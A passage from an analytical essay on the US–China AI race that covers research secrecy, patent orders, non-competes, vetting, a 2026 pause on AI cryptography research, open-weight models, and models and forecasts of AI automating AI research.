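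AI labs could copy this kind of secrecy fairly easily by withholding particular measurements while letting their own staff talk. But their secrets will rarely stay valuable for as long, because a four-year-old training method is usually of little use to a frontier lab, whereas the Nagasaki design was still worth copying after four years.

### Secret patents, lost journals and job contracts

A country that keeps knowledge from an enemy usually keeps it from its own inventors too. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The inventors couldn't publish their inventions or apply for patents abroad until the office lifted the orders, and it lifted most of them together at the end of the war. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2023) used these orders to study how secrecy affects research.

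Companies that received secrecy orders moved their patenting into other kinds of technology, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. The policy also made inventions harder to sell and led to fewer later inventions that built on them. ITIF's *Secret Patents Filed in 1945 Were Cited 15 Percent More* (2019) reports Gross's finding that inventors cited secret patents from 1945 about 15% more often than those from 1940, which had been kept secret years longer. Both groups were under secrecy orders, so the comparison isn't simply between important inventions and trivial ones. But radar and electronics changed a lot between 1940 and 1945, so some of the difference may have other causes.

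Gross also finds that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view. It is much harder to establish whether this harmed Germany or Japan, and a country at war might consider the secrecy worth having fewer inventions in the 1950s.

The First World War shows how losing access to foreign research affects scientists. From 1914, journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war the Allied countries kept German and Austrian scientists out of international conferences and associations until the mid-1920s. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists whose fields had depended on leading foreign research with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. The first group published fewer papers in the best journals, produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer of the new scientific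 terms that later appeared in patents.

The best research mattered most, since scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost about twice as much productivity as those who had relied on the top 3%.

This is good evidence for both sides. Aschenbrenner could point out that cutting a rival off from the best research holds it back. But scientists in both camps suffered, because each had been using the other's discoveries. The United States would risk the same loss if Chinese labs responded to American secrecy by no longer publishing their own research. So far they have mostly continued to publish, so American labs get the benefit of secrecy without much retaliation.

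Employers can also try to protect know-how with non-compete agreements, the contracts that California refuses to enforce. Many scholars think this refusal helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer companies around Boston. The two regions differed in many other ways, so a change of law in Michigan provides a better test. The state had banned non-competes since 1905 but repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, while reforming its competition law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that Michigan's inventors then became about 8% less likely to change employers than inventors in comparable states. Marx and others later found that Michigan also lost inventors to states that didn't enforce non-competes.

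A broader study by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) examined changes in many states' laws. Patenting fell by 16–19% over the ten years after non-competes became easier to enforce. However, Jessica Jeffers has found that established companies invest more when they can keep their staff, although fewer new companies appear.

These results are about movement within one country. When an engineer takes a training method from Google to Anthropic, Google loses an advantage but the United States doesn't. A government that wants a national lead would therefore want ideas to move freely between its own labs but not beyond them. Company secrecy serves this goal poorly because it makes American labs use compute to rediscover one another's results.

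### Vetting against recruitment

A country could try to keep know-how at home by restricting who works on secret projects. A crude rule would admit only researchers whose first degree is from an American university, which would exclude about two-thirds of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States. In the production function from earlier, with σ at 1 and compute weighted at two-thirds, losing them would lower American research effort by about 30%. That is three times the slowdown that Aschenbrenner thinks the country should accept.

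A real rule would probably use citizenship rather than the country of a researcher's first degree. That would exclude fewer people, because many researchers with foreign first degrees have become American citizens, and some were born American and studied abroad. The government could also apply the rule only to the most sensitive work. Aschenbrenner thinks only a few dozen people at each lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough. Vetting them would be far cheaper than vetting everybody, if the lab could tell in advance which ideas would matter.

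The Manhattan Project suggests that nationality is a poor way to identify spies. A rule against foreign first degrees would have kept out the German-born Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, but also Fermi, Szilard and Hans Bethe, without whom the bomb might have come too late for the war. It would have admitted Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate from New York who also passed bomb secrets to the Soviets. In 1940 US Army investigators advised against employing Fermi and Szilard on secret work, but the government hired them anyway.

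Vetting puts off some of the people it would have cleared. An American top-secret clearance often takes more than half a year, about as long as China lags behind in AI, and a good researcher can get another job in the meantime. Many scientists also want to publish. Scott Stern found in 2004 that biologists accepted roughly 20% lower pay from employers who let them take part in open science. AI labs can afford to pay people more to make up for publishing less, but money may not satisfy someone who wants to be known for a discovery. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back its most strategic papers on generative AI for six months, and that the stricter rules had frustrated some researchers.

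China's travel limits create the same conflict between guarding secrets and attracting researchers.

### The pause in cryptography research

American officials have recently tried to restrict one small part of AI research. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The labs reported later, more serious discoveries privately to the US government.

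The National Security Agency (NSA), America's main code-breaking agency, then asked the labs to pause such work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, Anthropic had paused its research since October and Google since November. OpenAI had paused as well. VandeHei is less sure that every lab complied.

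On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made that argument. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure, so that engineers can repair systems before attackers learn about a flaw. She objects to slowing discovery itself, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no such commercial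 interest hold the same view.

Her distinction seems right. Withholding the details of an attack gives banks and software companies time to adopt newer encryption, and the two labs plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027. Stopping the research leaves the old weaknesses in place and gives foreign labs time to find them. One of Reuters' sources said the delay at Anthropic was nearly two months and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That comparison exaggerates the danger to the general American lead because the pause applied only to cryptography, though two months could matter in that field.

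The NSA is also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and getting a first look at any important finding. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own discoveries. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) expects some American cryptographers to leave for Europe and some of the best foreign students to stay away. He also describes new rules from Anthropic that stop customers from using its models to look for attacks on widely used encryption. Anthropic expects the rules to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but because cryptographers are a tiny share of its customers, those sessions could still be a large part of their work.

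OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make these decisions because its interest in encryption is unusually strong. The NSA denies trying to slow AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). By 8 December, nobody outside the talks knew whether its proposals would become binding.

### Closed labs and open weights

The leading American labs earn revenue by keeping their weights private, and that revenue pays for more chips. They can also watch for misuse and cut off a customer. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, points out that developers lose much of this oversight when anyone can run the model, but users gain privacy because they don't have to send the developer their data.

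Privacy matters especially to Chinese labs with customers abroad. A German manufacturer that wouldn't send its designs to a server in Hangzhou may be happy to run DeepSeek's model on its own computers. Because the manufacturer supplies the chips, a Chinese lab that is short of compute can gain millions of users by letting people download its model, without having to serve them all itself. Outside programmers will also find faults and write useful software for free.

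In return, the lab gives up much of the revenue from its model and most of its control over it. Competitors can sell access to the model more cheaply, and engineers at OpenAI or Google can study its design. Chinese labs often explain their methods in technical reports too, and American labs with ten times the compute may benefit more from a good idea than the lab that published it.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that secrecy offers only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly, and that his company's real advantage was the experience its staff gained. He also said that publishing earns researchers respect and helps attract talent. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's view, and it suits a company in second place, because DeepSeek gives away little by publishing a model that is months behind the best American one.

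A Chinese lab that took the lead would have much more to lose by releasing its models openly. Alibaba built its reputation on open-weight Qwen models, but since early 2025 it has kept some of its largest ones closed and sold access to them.

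## What changes when AI does the research

Chips and researchers stop being separate inputs once an AI model can do a researcher's job. A lab can then run many copies of the model at once, and the number of copies depends on how much compute it has. Whitfill and Wu write a lab's total research labour as

L = H + A × K / c

where H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute that runs finished models, and A is the quality of the lab's algorithms. The last term, c, is the compute one copy needs to do the work of one person when A is 1.

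Suppose country X has 2,000 researchers and can run AI copies that do the work of 20,000 more, while country Y has 6,000 researchers and can run copies that do the work of 2,000 more. Without AI labour, Y has three times as many researchers as X. With it, X leads by 22,000 to 8,000. If both countries then double the number of copies they can run on the same chips, X's lead grows to 42,000 to 10,000. As the models become more efficient, X's lead approaches ten to one, the ratio of its AI copies to Y's.

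The formula assumes that a copy of an AI model can do everything a researcher does. Today's models can't, so the question is how much of the work they already do.

### How much research AI does now

AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, but that is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. AI code is often longer than human code for the same job, and some of it nobody would have bothered to write before. For a broader measure, Anthropic sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one, though Tadepalli notes that it published only the overall shares.

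Staff surveys are another source, but people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI. Anthropic published a survey suggesting that its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the figure and proposed that an outside group question the staff instead.

Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, chips and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

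The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work.

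METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic had credited human research for Claude Mythos Preview's large jump in ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much more likely.

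Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The 80% figure is therefore an informed opinion, though it comes from people who saw the data and took no payment from the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

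### The labour behind a doubling

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains step by step why doubling overall progress would take much more than twice the labour. Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence.

Models improve through better methods and larger training runs. If each normally contributes half of the progress and training runs grow no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows as before, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

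Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because some effort is lost when people work in parallel.

The assumption of equal weights matters a lot. Labs' budgets suggest a weight of about two-thirds on compute. With that weight and σ at 1, tripling the pace would take 27 times the labour. If σ were 0.2, even unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 11%. Labour alone could triple research effort only if σ were at least 0.73. So if AI labour caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of σ is probably wrong.

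But Anthropic may have increased its experiment compute too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. In one version of the argument, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, so doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times the labour. If experiment compute also doubles, doubling the labour is enough, and the extra labour alone would have raised progress by only 46%.

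This is an inference from incentives rather than a measurement of Anthropic's chips. If it is right, a country with few spare chips would get much less out of the same AI assistants.

### Forecasts for 2027

METR's findings led some forecasters to expect automated AI research much sooner. The AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during that year. The group uses the term Superhuman AI Researcher for the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to reach this point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before November, even the member of the group who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

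They combined METR's 1.9 with its guess of 80%. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They then estimated a date using several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated tasks | Late 2027 |
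| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods rely on data from one company and several use the same METR estimate. The full model had also failed badly, since in August its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on an explanation.

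Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions this year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported forecasts only slightly shorter than before. Revising a forecast after important new evidence is reasonable, but one that moves by more than a year in three months could move again, so 2027 seems possible rather than established.

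### Tasks that only people can do

The February date depends partly on research judgement. In the typical run that matches METR's figure, AI was already as good as a median researcher at choosing what to try by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI makes no highly significant contributions on its own.

Tadepalli's October model shows why a few remaining human tasks could matter so much. It divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. People can do any task, but AI copies are useless on the rest. With H human researchers and AI labour equivalent to N more, research capacity is

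R = [α^(1/σ) × N^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. The formula applies until α reaches N/(H + N). Beyond that point, people and copies simply add together, as in Whitfill and Wu's version.

Country X reaches that point only when AI can do 91% of the tasks, because it has so many copies and so few people. Country Y reaches it at 25%. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the two countries have the following capacity, measured in researchers:

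| Share of tasks AI can do | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 25% | 3,900 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 8,600 | 8,000 |
| 80% | 19,800 | 8,000 |
| 91% or more | 22,000 | 8,000 |

X's large advantage in chips therefore barely puts it ahead when AI can do half the tasks. At that stage, doubling its AI copies to 40,000 would raise its capacity by only 11%. Adding 1,000 human researchers would raise it by 38%, at least as much as unlimited copies would.

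This stage might not last long. Tadepalli links α to the length of the tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. One doubling would therefore raise α from 50% to 80%, and X would go from rough equality with Y to more than twice Y's capacity.

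The 60% figure comes from just 96 tasks, mostly in software, and depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. But choosing which experiment to run may take a person ten minutes and still be among the last things AI does well. If so, α could rise quickly and then stall, and a few people with good judgement would remain very valuable.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

Better algorithms let a lab run more copies of its AI on the same chips, and those copies can look for still better algorithms. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with no new chips or people. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

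Whitfill and Wu show that the outcome depends heavily on σ, which again measures how easily labour and experiment compute can replace each other. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, where φ describes how hard new ideas are to find and λ how much progress researchers lose by working in parallel. With φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.8, the sum is 1.3 and progress explodes. When σ is exactly 1, λ is multiplied by labour's weight, which is one-third if compute's weight is two-thirds. The sum is then 0.77 and the loop fades. When σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

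Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute and finds two other conditions for keeping the loop going. AI has to take over new tasks fast enough, and it has to become cheaper to run fast enough, or the same number of copies must cover more tasks. On past trends, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the required factor of 2. The first condition looks easier to meet. Both hold in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability, because the data are too poor. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten between sources.

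Duplicated work could slow the loop further. Thousands of copies of one model have the same training, so they may propose the same experiments and probably disagree less than 6,000 people from different universities would. If λ is 0.5, X's 2.75-fold advantage in labour makes it at most 1.66 times as fast. Running fewer copies at a higher speed would avoid some of the duplication, but they would still have to wait for experiments.

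### Consequences for chips, visas and secrets

METR has measured only one of the steps by which AI assistants could give a country the lead, the faster rise in one company's benchmark scores. How much AI contributed to that rise is a judgement, and the figure of a tenfold gain in labour comes from a formula and employees' own reports. No one has yet observed AI labour changing one country's lead over another, so the consequences below are arguments.

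The case for compute becomes stronger, because chips now supply labour as well as experiments. With σ at 1 and a two-thirds weight on compute, the production function gives a country with ten times Y's experiment compute but a third of its researchers 3.2 times Y's research effort. If AI labour turns that shortage of researchers into a lead of 22,000 to 8,000, the country's research effort rises to 6.5 times Y's.

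Chip controls would therefore do more damage as models improve. Halving the compute Y uses to run copies cuts its labour by 12.5% at first. If the same chips can later run four times as many copies, the same cut reduces its labour by 29%. Y would also have fewer chips for experiments.

Current chip controls are poorly suited to limiting AI systems that do research, because they mainly restrict arithmetic rather than memory speed. These systems could also run in many small data centres, including rented ones below the American limit. Blocking them would take much closer attention to memory and to small data centres abroad.

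Visa policy matters mostly before AI can do nearly all research tasks, and perhaps most just before that point. Losing 1,000 researchers would cut X's research labour by half if AI couldn't help, but by only 4.5% once AI copies could fully replace people. In the stage between these two, each human researcher is worth more than before, because there are many copies to direct and few people to do the tasks AI can't. If that stage comes in 2027, the case for favouring experienced researchers over new students becomes even stronger.

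Secrecy also becomes more important, because stolen weights would provide research labour as well as a product. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights. A thief would still need compute to run the model. If Y had no research model of its own and stole X's, its chips would run 2,000 copies and raise its labour by a third, leaving it far behind X's 22,000. A rival with plenty of chips would gain much more. If open-weight models become good enough at research, Y might not need to steal one.

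Stolen models would go out of date sooner if progress were faster, but a model that does research can help build its own replacement, which GPT-4 could not do. That weakens the argument that weights are worth less than methods.

Lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and AI labour could also make that measure misleading. Suppose country Y is seven months behind country X and both are improving at the same rate, and then AI doubles X's pace but leaves Y's unchanged. After a year, the measured lag would have grown by only two and a half months, to nine and a half, but Y would need 19 months at its own pace to reach the level X had by then. Chinese labs also use AI in their research, so their pace has probably risen too, but no outside group has published a comparable assessment of them.
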